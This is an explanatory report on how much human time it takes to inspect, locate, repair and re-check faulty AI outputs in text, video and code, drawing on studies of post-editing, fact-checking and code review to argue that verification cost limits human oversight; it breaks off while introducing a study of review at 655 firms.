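# How the cost of correcting AI outputs limits human oversight in text, code, images, video, robot actions and agent trajectories

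## What it takes to check and correct an AI output

Human oversight of an AI system consists largely of people checking its outputs and correcting errors. These outputs include text, code, images, video, robot movements and the long records that AI agents leave as they work through a task on a computer. Correcting an output takes far more labour for some of these types of output, or modalities, than for others. This matters for any training method, working procedure or legal rule that relies on human judgement to keep an AI system acceptable, because these oversight schemes work only if people have enough time to make the corrections.

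Suppose a language model writes "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1968." A reader who knows the date reads the sentence in three seconds, notices the wrong year, replaces one digit and glances at the result. The rest of the sentence doesn't change.

Suppose a video model makes a ten-second clip of a woman pouring tea, and for half a second her left hand has six fingers. The viewer has to watch the clip, probably twice, to be sure of what looked odd. At 24 frames a second, the fault appears in about 12 of the 240 frames, and someone has to step through the clip to find them. That person then paints out the extra finger in each one, keeping skin, light and movement consistent between frames, and replays the clip to check for flicker. They could instead request another clip with almost no effort, but it will show a different pour, perhaps a different woman, and may have a new fault.

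### Four pieces of work

Correcting the sentence and correcting the clip involve the same four pieces of work:

- Inspection (I) is looking at an output to decide whether it is acceptable.
- Fault location (L) is finding which part of a faulty output is wrong.
- Repair (R) is changing the faulty part and keeping the rest.
- Re-checking (V) is looking again to see whether the repair worked and whether it spoiled anything else.

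All four count human time only. Machine time matters when a person has to sit and wait for it.

The four steps are hard to tell apart in the sentence, because a reader who notices the wrong year has already located it, so L is about zero. They are easier to distinguish in the clip, where a viewer can be certain that something is off about a hand and still need a while to find the frames. An output has text-like editability when a person can find a part, change it easily and leave everything else as it was, which means that L, R and V are all small.

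### Repair or redo

A reviewer can also redo a faulty output by discarding it and having the system produce another. Whether this takes less work than correcting the output depends on how often the system produces acceptable ones. Let q be the share of outputs that are acceptable without correction, and p = 1 − q the share that are not.

A reviewer who repairs will inspect every output once and do the other three jobs only on the faulty ones. Each accepted output then costs, on average,

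I + p(L + R + V).

A reviewer who redoes never locates or mends anything. They inspect, reject, inspect the next attempt and carry on until one passes, which takes 1/q attempts on average. If a new attempt takes no other human time, each accepted output costs

I/q.

Repair is cheaper when I + p(L + R + V) < I/q. Subtracting I from both sides leaves p(L + R + V) < I(1 − q)/q, and since 1 − q is just p, it cancels:

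L + R + V < I/q.

By the time the reviewer knows that an output is faulty, they have already inspected it once. They can then either repair it, which takes L + R + V, or start over, which takes I/q.

The derivation assumes that reviewers notice every fault and reject nothing good, that one repair is enough, and that attempts are independent. All the numbers in the two worked cases below are invented.

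| | Paragraph | Ten-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, I | 30 s | 10 s |
| Acceptable share, q | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Threshold, I/q | 60 s | 100 s |
| L + R + V | 5 + 15 + 10 = 30 s | 20 + 600 + 10 = 630 s |
| Cost per accepted output, repairing | 45 s | 577 s |
| Cost per accepted output, redoing | 60 s | 100 s |

So the reviewer should repair the paragraph but discard the clip and generate a new one. The clip has the higher threshold because nine clips in ten fail, so getting a good one by redoing it takes fairly long. A fairly slow repair would therefore still be worthwhile, but not one of ten minutes. A tool that cut the painting to one minute would bring L + R + V down to 90 seconds and make repair the better choice for the clip too.

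Independence is probably the weakest of the assumptions. Suppose the q of 0.1 is an average over requests, half of them easy (q = 0.19) and half hard (q = 0.01). Redoing then takes about 526 seconds on average, not 100, because the hard requests need many more attempts. For a hard request the threshold is 1,000 seconds, so ten minutes of painting can be worthwhile. But a reviewer can learn from a failure and reword the request, which raises q but adds some time W to each new attempt. The condition then becomes L + R + V < (I + W)/q. If a repair works only with probability r, the reviewer needs 1/r tries on average, so the left-hand side becomes (L + R + V)/r.

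*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, includes similar calculations. It compared AI models with experienced professionals on work from 44 occupations, much of it documents, slides and spreadsheets. On the 220 tasks released with the study, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the job by hand, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 took 4.5 minutes to produce its version, and graders preferred it to the professional's 39% of the time. Someone who keeps asking for new drafts until one is preferred to the professional's work would therefore spend about (4.5 + 109)/0.39 = 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working by hand. Someone who tries the model once and then does a failed task by hand would be only 1.12 times as fast.

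Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this is too harsh on the model, since a professional would adjust the prompt after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. Beating a professional's work is also a stricter test than being acceptable. When other experts re-rated a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar".

The bigger gap is that nobody in this exercise repaired a draft. The one-try formula adds a full 404 minutes for every draft that loses, however small its fault. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) replaced that assumption with a range of repair times, from zero to a complete redo by hand, and found that the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56. If someone spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, even a flawless model that answered instantly could not make the work more than 3.7 times faster.

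### Faults that get through

Reviewers miss things, and missed faults hurt redoing more than repairing. Suppose a reviewer catches a fault with probability s, never rejects a good output, and makes only sound repairs. If the reviewer repairs, the share of accepted outputs that are still faulty is p(1 − s). If the reviewer redoes, it is

p(1 − s) / (q + p(1 − s)),

which is larger, because each rejected attempt makes way for a new one that may slip past. Take the clip again, with q = 0.1, and let the reviewer catch nine faults in ten. Repairing leaves 9% of the accepted clips faulty. Redoing leaves 47%. Redoing also *appears* to get cheaper, at 53 seconds per accepted clip instead of 100, since the reviewer stops early whenever a bad clip gets through.

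Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect when automatic tests did the checking. They had models of varying strength write short programs, kept those that passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests (small checks on a program's behaviour), and ran these against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had more false passes, meaning programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set, and no number of extra attempts could remove them. When they assigned a penalty to each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and it could be zero for a weak model and a high penalty.

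Lijo models how long a person should inspect an output by treating inspection as a search. If a fault is present, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A missed fault takes c minutes to deal with later, and a repair takes R minutes. To minimise total time, a reviewer should inspect for κ ln(p/p†) minutes, where p is the fault rate and p† = κ/(c − R), and shouldn't inspect at all if p is below p†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, p† is about 0.85%. The reviewer should then look for about 12 minutes at a fault rate of 10%, and for less than one minute at 1%.

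Missed faults therefore come to 0.85% of outputs in both cases. A better AI system saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the faults that remain in accepted work, until the system is so good that inspection is no longer worth the time. Making outputs easier to inspect, which lowers κ, does reduce them. These exact results depend on the exponential search curve, and Lijo reports that the logarithmic rule fails under other curves. A weaker result still holds: a reviewer who overrates the system spends no more time than a well-informed one and misses at least as many faults.

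Some evidence supports that pattern. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it mostly stopped checking, and 22.5% of the briefs went out wrong. This is weak evidence about people because it comes from one AI model following costs written into its prompt. Lijo also reworks the data from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Too much trust in GPT-4 would explain the difference in accuracy, but so would low stakes, and Lijo notes that the data can't separate the two.

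Inspection may also stop suddenly rather than decline gradually. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, and who redoes the task by hand after finding an error. They show that a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can determine whether a perfectly rational worker checks the AI's output at all. Similarly, when Lijo's AI reviewer had the true error rate, it looked up either all nine figures or none in 96% of its reviews.

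### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a system's outputs that people have time to inspect. It equals the time available divided by the time needed to inspect every output (the number of outputs multiplied by the time each takes), capped at 100%.

A team with 40 hours of reviewing time a week and 10,000 paragraphs to check would need 125 hours at the table's 45 seconds each, so it could cover 32% of them. For 10,000 accepted clips at 100 seconds each, coverage would be about 14%. If the system triples its output and the team stays the same size, both figures fall to a third of their values. The team can raise coverage by spending less time on each output, but the easiest way to do that is to look less carefully. A coverage figure is therefore of little use without the rate of missed faults.

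### Five properties that set the costs

Skimming lowers both I and L, at some risk of missed faults, and text is easier to skim than speech or video. A reader can scan a page and slow down at a doubtful figure. Speech and video play at a set pace. A listener or viewer can speed them up or skip ahead, but may then easily miss a half-second fault.

How much must be re-checked after a repair depends on whether the repair causes collateral changes, which are unwanted changes outside the part it was meant to alter. If they are impossible, a reviewer needs to re-check only the altered part, but if they are likely, the re-check approaches a full inspection. The amount of work also depends on where the fault is. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised AI services, calculates this for a tree of AI agents in which each one builds on the one above. Re-running only the failed agent and everything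 below it saves over 99% of the computing when the error is at a leaf, but nothing when it is at the root.

When they have the choice, people seem to repair small faults by hand and ask for a new attempt when the whole output is wrong. *OmniScribble* (2026) describes a tool that animates sketches and pauses twice, once to show which strokes it has grouped into objects and once to show the path each object will follow. The user can accept each proposal, repair it by hand or ask for a new one. Eight participants accepted 27 of 32 proposals immediately. In interviews, they said they fixed small errors by hand, such as a misassigned stroke, partly because a new attempt might overwrite parts that were already right. They asked for a new attempt when the whole movement was wrong, such as when it ran backwards. In two of the five corrections, they asked for a new attempt and then repaired it by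 hand. Paths that needed correcting took a median of 93 seconds, compared with 37 for the others, but there were only four of them. Because the tool lets people correct strokes and paths before any frames exist, they can edit an animation somewhat as they would edit text.

Repairing an output can also work better than regenerating it when an AI does the repair. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) reports on 27 small programs for AI chips that were nearly right. An AI repair agent fixed 18 of them in a single run. Regenerating each program three times produced working versions of 11 and used much more computing. Four of those 11 were programs the repair agent had failed to fix, so regenerating was still useful in some cases.

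When automatic tests exist, they can do much of the inspection and re-check a repair with almost no extra effort. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check, and almost anyone can tell whether a website works, even if it took engineers years to write. The quality of the test matters too. A proof checker never passes a wrong proof, but Stroebl and colleagues found that unit tests do pass wrong programs. No comparable test exists for whether a hand in a generated image looks natural.

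The work of correcting an output depends on whether it can be reversed, which means restoring the world, or a computer system, to its state before the action. A bad draft in a folder needs no reversal, but a deleted database has to be restored from a backup, and an email that someone has already read can't be taken back. Reversal adds labour to R, and where it is impossible, the harm from a missed fault can be almost any size. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their time calculations leave this harm out. The experts who re-rated GPT-5's failures judged about 3% of them catastrophic.

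*Correction also depends on whether the output waits for the reviewer or acts at once.* A paragraph can wait, and so can a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it joins the main program. A moving robot arm does not wait, so whoever oversees it has to inspect its action in the time the movement allows. They correct it through a takeover, which means seizing control of the machine and replacing its action with their own. The repair-or-redo condition doesn't apply here as it stands, because it assumes that the faulty output will wait while someone decides what to do with it.

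### A common measure

Correction times can't be compared directly when they are measured in different units, such as seconds per paragraph, minutes per clip, words per hour for people who edit translations, or review time per pull request for programmers. One common measure is human minutes per minute of output, which shows whether a reviewer can keep up with the machine. It suits speech, video and robot actions because they have a duration, but a paragraph of text has none.

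Another measure is checking time relative to the time needed to make the thing by hand. On the GDPval figures that is 109/404, or 27%. This ratio works for any modality in which people could do the job themselves, and it shows whether using the system saves labour at all. But coverage depends only on the absolute checking time, and the ratio is low for anything that is very slow to make by hand, such as a photorealistic clip, even if checking it takes more hours than anyone has.

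### Verification cost as a limit on delegation

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on human time. In the paper's model, it equals the verifier's wage multiplied by the time until the true outcome is known, divided by the verifier's experience. That delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. People can safely delegate a task only if automating it costs less than the human wage and verifying it costs less than the most anyone will pay for the assurance.

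Catalini and colleagues expect firms to delegate tasks that are cheap to automate even when they are too expensive to verify, because competition pushes firms to do so and much of the damage falls on others. They also expect reviewers to check only samples, since human time cannot grow as fast as machine output. Having one AI system check another makes verification look cheaper, but both systems may miss the same errors. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that Catalini compares the situation to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time.

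This model is theoretical and doesn't measure verification costs. It multiplies the wage by the whole delay before the outcome is known, so a task that needs ten minutes of attention can count as very expensive to verify if its results take years to appear. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that the verifier is liable throughout the delay. This is a reasonable way to price risk, but it doesn't estimate how many reviewers a firm would have to hire.

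John D. Cook's *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* (2025) takes a simpler approach, plotting the cost of errors against the cost of validation. Images are low on both, since errors seldom matter much and a glance is enough to check them. Text-to-speech needs somebody to listen to it, which is easy but still more than some producers will pay for. Cook mentions an AI-narrated audiobook whose producer left the pronunciation errors in, although the printed edition was of high quality. Code could go anywhere on the chart, depending on who asks for it and what it is for. An experienced programmer can check code they could have written themselves, but a non-programmer should not be generating code for a safety-critical system.

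Catalini and colleagues likewise count images among the early successes of AI because people can verify them in seconds. That claim is about I, and neither their core model nor Cook's chart accounts for repair. Someone can reject a picture in a second but need a long time to retouch it, so the picture belongs in the easy corner of the chart only if the next attempt is likely to be good.

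## Text: editors and translators correcting machine drafts

Translators were correcting machine output decades before chatbots existed. They call the work post-editing: a system produces a draft, and a person changes it until it is fit to use. Researchers measure the cost of post-editing in three ways:

- Technical effort is the number of edits, usually counted in words or characters.
- Cognitive effort is the thinking it takes to recognise an error and decide what to do about it. Researchers estimate it from pauses in typing, eye movements or the editors' own ratings.
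- Temporal effort is the total time, which includes the time spent thinking and the time spent typing.

An edit count measures only the size of the repair, R. The total correction time includes I + L + R + V, but doesn't show how long each step took.

### Correcting grammar

In *Time Is Effort* (2025), Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues timed eight professional editors as they corrected 5,789 English sentences. Each sentence came in three versions: the original and the outputs of two grammar-correction tools, GECToR and GEC-PD. A different editor corrected each version, for 17,367 corrections in all. Editors who worked from a tool's output also saw the original sentence. The researchers told the editors to make minimal edits and not to rewrite.

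Editors spent an average of 31.16 seconds on an original sentence, 26.82 seconds on one that GECToR had already corrected, and 27.46 seconds on one that GEC-PD had corrected. At these rates, an editor could get through about 134 sentences an hour with GECToR, compared with 116 without either tool.

That is a small reduction for tools built to correct sentences. One reason is that their outputs contained only 23–29% of the edits that an editor made when correcting the originals. Even after a second editor had finished correcting a tool's output, the result contained only 43–48% of the first editor's edits, so much of what editors change seems to be a matter of preference. Another likely reason is that someone checking a tool's output has to read both the original sentence and the tool's version, even when there is nothing left to correct.

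To find out which edits take the most time, Vadehra and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the seconds spent on a sentence from the edits it received. For each type of edit, the coefficient is the number of seconds added by one standard deviation more edits of that type. These are some of the coefficients:

| Feature | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Rewriting or paraphrasing | +10.15 |
| Punctuation | +4.55 |
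| Prepositions | +4.03 |
| Verbs | +3.37 |
| Spelling | +1.87 |
| Possessive nouns | +0.25 |
| Sentence needs no correction | −3.31 |

Rewriting has by far the largest effect, even though the instructions discouraged it. The coefficients partly reflect how common each type of edit is, so they don't measure the effect of a single edit.

The last row compares sentences that needed no correction with those that did. Vadehra and colleagues conclude from this that deciding whether a sentence needs correcting adds significantly to the time. They are probably right, but the coefficient measures this only indirectly. Editors had to make that decision about every sentence, including the correct ones, so most of the time it took would be in the regression's baseline.

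The regression also shows that edit counts predict editing time poorly. Its predictions correlate with the actual times at 0.565, so they explain about a third of the variation. They are off by almost 19 seconds on average, for sentences that take about half a minute.

### Newer systems

GECToR (2020) and GEC-PD (2019) predate current language models. A current model should leave far fewer grammatical errors, which should eliminate most of the time editors spent fixing leftovers. Editors would still need time to read and decide, and that time could grow because language models tend to change more. Vadehra and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-3.5 made nearly twice as many edits as older tools, and an editor has to check that each edit preserved the meaning. The four-second saving is therefore a poor guide to how much time a current tool would save.

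Professional translators still make many edits to the output of newer systems. In *APEX-VW*, Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran seven British health-service documents, about 42,000 words in total, through four translation systems in April 2026. Two professionals then edited the Spanish translations to publishable quality. Edits amounted to 6–10% of the words for DeepL and ModernMT, 34–39% for a system based on GPT-5, and 50–55% for Language Weaver. The systems can't be ranked from these figures, because each document went through only one of them. One professional edited all the documents with low edit rates and the other edited all those with high rates, so the gap may partly reflect their habits. The study doesn't report editing times.

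It does show that a simple correction may have to be made many times. In one document the term "virtual ward" occurs 35 times, and the system's main translation was *sala virtual*. The linguists preferred *unidad de hospitalización virtual*, so they had to make the same change repeatedly. In another document the term occurs 254 times, and the system translated 219 of these as *sala virtual* and the rest in various other ways. The editor had to find all the variants and settle on one. Translation software generally carries a correction over only to exact or nearly exact repetitions. Each change is trivial, but L and V grow with the length of the document, because a single missed instance leaves the text inconsistent.

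An editor could ask a model to make the repairs instead, but then text loses some of its advantage. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) examined models revising draft translations of literary texts. The models changed between 13% and 29% of the words, depending on the language. The translating model's confidence was no better than chance at predicting which words they changed. This suggests that the models weren't picking out weak spots, though low confidence is only a rough sign of an error. A person checking changes spread this widely would have to re-read the whole text.

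### Highlighting likely errors

If much of the work is finding errors, software could help by showing editors where to look. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four were timed as they edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The others supplied earlier corrections or judged the results.

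The 24 translators were split into four groups. The first saw no highlights. The second saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, the third on errors predicted by a specialised model called XCOMET, and the fourth on words where the translation model had been uncertain. Each group had three translators per language, with fast, average and slow workers spread evenly across the groups.

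None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Speed depended much more on the individual. All 24 translators later edited some text without highlights, so each could be compared with their own earlier speed. Of those who had worked with highlights, two-thirds had been slower with them on medical text, by a factor of up to two, and two-thirds had been faster with them on social media posts, by a factor of up to three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators may stop to check a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix a highlighted slip of style.

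They had also planted 13 serious errors in the translations, for example by deleting a negation, swapping numbers or corrupting an acronym.

| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Earlier translators' changes | 65% | 63% |
| XCOMET | 62% | 60% |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

Highlights seem to have helped, but translators who saw uncertainty highlights still left 40% of the planted errors uncorrected, even though every one was marked. In one abstract, the planted error was the removal of "no" from "no significant differences". Three of the six translators without highlights restored the word, compared with two of the six who saw uncertainty highlights.

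Some of the improvement may not come from the highlights' positions. None of the translators without highlights corrected one particular acronym, while the group that saw earlier translators' changes corrected it 58% of the time, although it wasn't marked for them. Highlights may have made people more alert in general, or the groups of six may have differed. Most translators said that highlights didn't help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction".

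### Errors that editors leave standing

Knowledge of the subject also affects how many errors an editor notices. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) asked two groups to correct French machine translations of English research abstracts on language technology. One group had 16 experts in that subject, and the other had four people from the translation field, whom the study calls translators although not all worked as translators. The researchers then marked the errors in 24 abstracts that both groups had edited.

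| | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Faulty passages changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Faulty passages left unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| Correct passages made wrong | 33 | 26 |
| Errors remaining | 131 | 190 |

The translators left 37% of the faulty passages unchanged, and the experts left 19%. Minder and colleagues report these figures as 30.25% and 14.02% because their total also includes correct passages that an editor changed. On a 100-point quality scale, the machine translations averaged 62, the translators' versions 78 and the experts' versions 87.

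Besides their general knowledge, the experts knew what the text was supposed to mean, because the researchers encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers. There were also only four translators, so one careless person could affect the result considerably. But the experts themselves introduced a quarter of the errors that remained in their versions.

The translators changed about 8% of the words, at least ten percentage points less than the experts, but this does not necessarily mean that their drafts needed less work. Minder and colleagues suggest that translators learn to make only necessary changes, or that they may have lacked the knowledge to spot the errors. In the second case, the low edit count is a sign of poor checking. No measure of post-editing effort includes the harm caused by errors that nobody noticed.

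### Small edits that take a long time

Edit counts can be a poor measure of an editor's effort, even when the editor finds the error. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a draft that puts the temperature of an experiment at 273 K when it was 298 K. Edits are usually measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. This correction has a distance of only 2, but the editor has to suspect the figure and may have to check the laboratory records. Changing "big" to "considerable" takes a moment but has a distance of 11.

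The same problem affects other small changes. If a draft says that researchers measured RNA with Western blotting, the editor needs to know that Western blotting detects proteins to see the mistake. If it says "state-of-the-art" where the results justify only "competitive", the editor has to check the results.

Fang and colleagues therefore propose a distance that gives more weight to changes in facts, methods and claims than to changes in wording. They tested it on CoAuthor, a collection of logs from people writing stories and essays with AI suggestions. Its correlation with editing time was 0.69, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.31 for a measure that counts editing operations. The improvement over Levenshtein distance is modest, perhaps because few edits to a story require looking up a measurement. The temperature example shows how the measures can differ, but these logs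 contain few corrections of that kind.

### Faults without a location

Some faults are spread throughout a draft. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts of wedding vows, apology letters and similar texts until they sounded like their own writing. Participants also wrote texts without help. The researchers used a model that represents an author's writing habits to compare the styles.

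People replaced words, changed punctuation and simplified flowery sentences, which moved the drafts towards their own styles. But the edited texts remained closer to the language model's style than to the editor's, and they resembled other people's edited texts more than the editor's unaided writing.

Participants rated their edited texts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measured similarity. They may have missed traces of the model's style, or the measurement may pick up habits that people don't regard as part of their style. Participants also wrote the unaided texts for different tasks, which could inflate the measured difference in style.

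Participants found that writing alone took somewhat more effort and time than editing, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a draft in future. They found the edited result acceptable. But if the style that remains after editing counts as a fault, changing a word here and there won't remove it, and a thorough repair may mean writing the text again.

### Checking facts and citations

A reader who doesn't know when Apollo 11 landed has to look it up to check a claim about the date, and a long report by an AI research system may contain hundreds of such claims.

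For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students to check such reports. The students had published in the relevant fields and written the research questions themselves, and they chose the reports they felt most confident about. In a pilot, a single difficult claim could take hours to resolve, so the researchers selected 40 important or risky claims per report. The exercise took more than 400 hours of expert time.

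A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they got only 60.8% right. Four in five of the test claims were faulty, so even if the students misjudged every sound claim, they must also have misjudged at least 24% of the faulty ones.

The students' accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed verdicts and evidence from three AI checkers, each stronger than the last. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable when they audit someone else's evidence than when they start from scratch. That seems plausible, but the students saw the same claims repeatedly, and some of the gain could come from deferring to a checker that happened to be right.

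Checking citations can be quicker. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes in AI research reports, each checking task took a person about ten minutes on average. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for such reports, notes that a claim may rely on a citation several sentences or even sections earlier, which the checker then has to find.

Software can do some of this checking. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that compares claims in scientific manuscripts with the works they cite. The manuscripts had a median of 39 references and about 60 claims, and the tool took a median of 634 seconds on each, mostly to retrieve the sources. That doesn't include the time a person needs to check the doubtful cases. The tool also tended to underrate support. It labelled 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" where a human annotator had chosen "supported", and each of these creates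 unnecessary work.

A lenient checker saves time but misses faults. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 people assessed whether 80 claims from AI reports were fully supported by excerpts from the cited sources. A language model's ratings matched theirs 69% of the time. In 85% of the mismatches, the model rated a claim as fully supported and the person did not. When the researchers excluded one system whose claims people often found confusing, the match rate rose to 75%, so clearer writing may make a report easier to check.

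### Cheap repairs and expensive inspection

Repairing and re-checking a text take little effort when a person edits it by hand and the fault is in one place. Locating the fault is easy for a misspelt word, but not for a style that runs through the whole draft. Inspecting the text is easy only if the reader can judge it from what is on the page and what they already know.

Suppose a report contains 100 factual claims, of which five are wrong. Checking each claim takes ten minutes, and correcting a wrong one takes five. Checking the whole report takes 1,000 minutes and correcting it takes 25, so a tool that made every correction instantly would save only about 2% of the labour. Redoing the report would be worse than correcting it, because the new version would need another 1,000 minutes of checking. Even if corrections took no time, a reviewer working 40 hours a week could check only two such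 reports and part of a third.

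## Code: what happened to review when agents wrote more of it

People should find it easier to keep up with machine-written code than with machine-written prose. Unlike prose, code can be checked by running it, and programmers' tools show exactly what changed and can restore an earlier version in seconds. Even so, review has become one of the main bottlenecks for software teams since AI agents began to write much of the code.

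### From submission to merging

Suppose an online shop charges some customers one cent too much on discounted orders. Someone describes the problem in an issue tracker, a shared list of tasks, and gives it to an AI coding agent. The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the program, so its changes don't affect the running shop. It edits three lines in a function that rounds prices and saves them as a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description. It then submits a pull request, which goes through these steps:

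1. A server builds the program with the changes and runs the team's tests.
2. The author or an automatic tool picks one or more reviewers.
3. A reviewer opens the comparison view, which shows the old and new lines together, and attaches comments to particular lines.
4. The author, or the author's agent, answers the comments and revises the code. The tests run again, and the reviewer looks at the revision.
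5. The reviewer approves the pull request, and someone merges it into the main program. The team later packages merged changes into a release for users.

The comparison view shortens inspection because the reviewer reads three changed lines and their surroundings instead of the whole program. It also shows any stray edits the agent made in other files. The tests do part of the inspection before a person looks, and they run again after every revision. Version control, the system that stores the commits, lets a programmer easily undo a merged change with another commit, but that doesn't refund customers the shop overcharged in the meantime.

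In code review, the reviewer inspects the code, finds faults and re-checks it after the author fixes them. When the author is an agent, the fixes take almost no human time, but a person still has to read each revision. Asking the agent to start again is seldom better, because the reviewer would then have to inspect a whole new set of changes, whereas a revision usually alters only a few lines.

Code is as easy to edit as text, but an edit can change what the program does elsewhere. Suppose the shop's tax report uses the same rounding function. The three edited lines now change the tax totals too, but the comparison view shows no change in the tax report because nobody edited it. If the team never wrote a test for those totals, every test passes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), one developer described a similar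 case. An AI-written change fixed the intended problem but would have disrupted how people view their mail nearly all the time. The team noticed only after the change was merged into the main program.

Reviewers need to understand more of the program as pull requests grow, but a side-by-side comparison of the old and new text doesn't help much with that. Gullstrand Heander notes in *Towards Modeling and Improving Human Centered Code Review* that review tools still centre on this comparison, much as the first ones did. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that code volume at Salesforce rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 changed lines. Reading such a change file by file doesn't show reviewers how the files work together.

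### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where people store code and review pull requests. Their data cover 2022 to 2026 and three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone.

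Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study, which compares people's activity before and after an event with that of similar people who didn't experience it. The event was a developer's first use of a tool. They matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks. They didn't use non-adopters from the same period because many apparent non-adopters may have been using AI privately. They also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI, as a placebo test.

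The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations.

| Measure | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps.

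Review can't explain the whole decline, because the biggest drop, from 17.3 to 2.8, comes between writing lines and saving commits, before any reviewer is involved. Part of that drop may only reflect agents writing long-winded code. Review could account for some of the fall from 2.5 for pull requests to 1.3 for releases, but so could decisions about what to ship and when, and many public projects have one developer and no reviewer. A release can also contain more changes than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain.

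More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data can't show which, and they don't cover software that companies build for internal use.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

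Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At 0.25, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, a firm minimizing its costs would raise its ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5%. At zero, it couldn't replace any human effort with AI output, as a bicycle maker can't use extra wheels to make up for missing frames.

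Take a team that finishes 100 features a year. Let C be the amount of code it produces and H the human effort it puts into review, both as multiples of today's level. If the two count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 means that the team's yearly output is

100 × [(C⁻³ + H⁻³)/2]^(−1/3).

If the team doubles the code and keeps review effort the same, output rises to 121 features. Ten times as much code raises it to 126, and any more adds practically nothing. If the team doubles the code and increases review effort by 50%, it finishes 168 features.

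The equal weights are assumed for this example, and a team for which code mattered more would have a higher ceiling. Demirer and colleagues estimated the 0.25 indirectly, by finding the elasticity that would make their model reproduce the shrinking effects in the table, rather than by observing firms replace reviewers with agents. Anything else that holds back releases therefore also lowers the estimate. The elasticity could rise as agents write code that needs less checking or take over more of the later work.

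### Review inside 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026) observed review more directly in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms monitor their engineering teams. The records combine GitHub activity with tasks from the issue tracker Jira, calendar entries, staff information and AI coding tool use. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for proprietary information but didn't review its scientific content.

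Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet. This comparison works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton defend that assumption by noting that security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth.

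The November 2026 version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main estimates of what happened after firms adopted coding agents:

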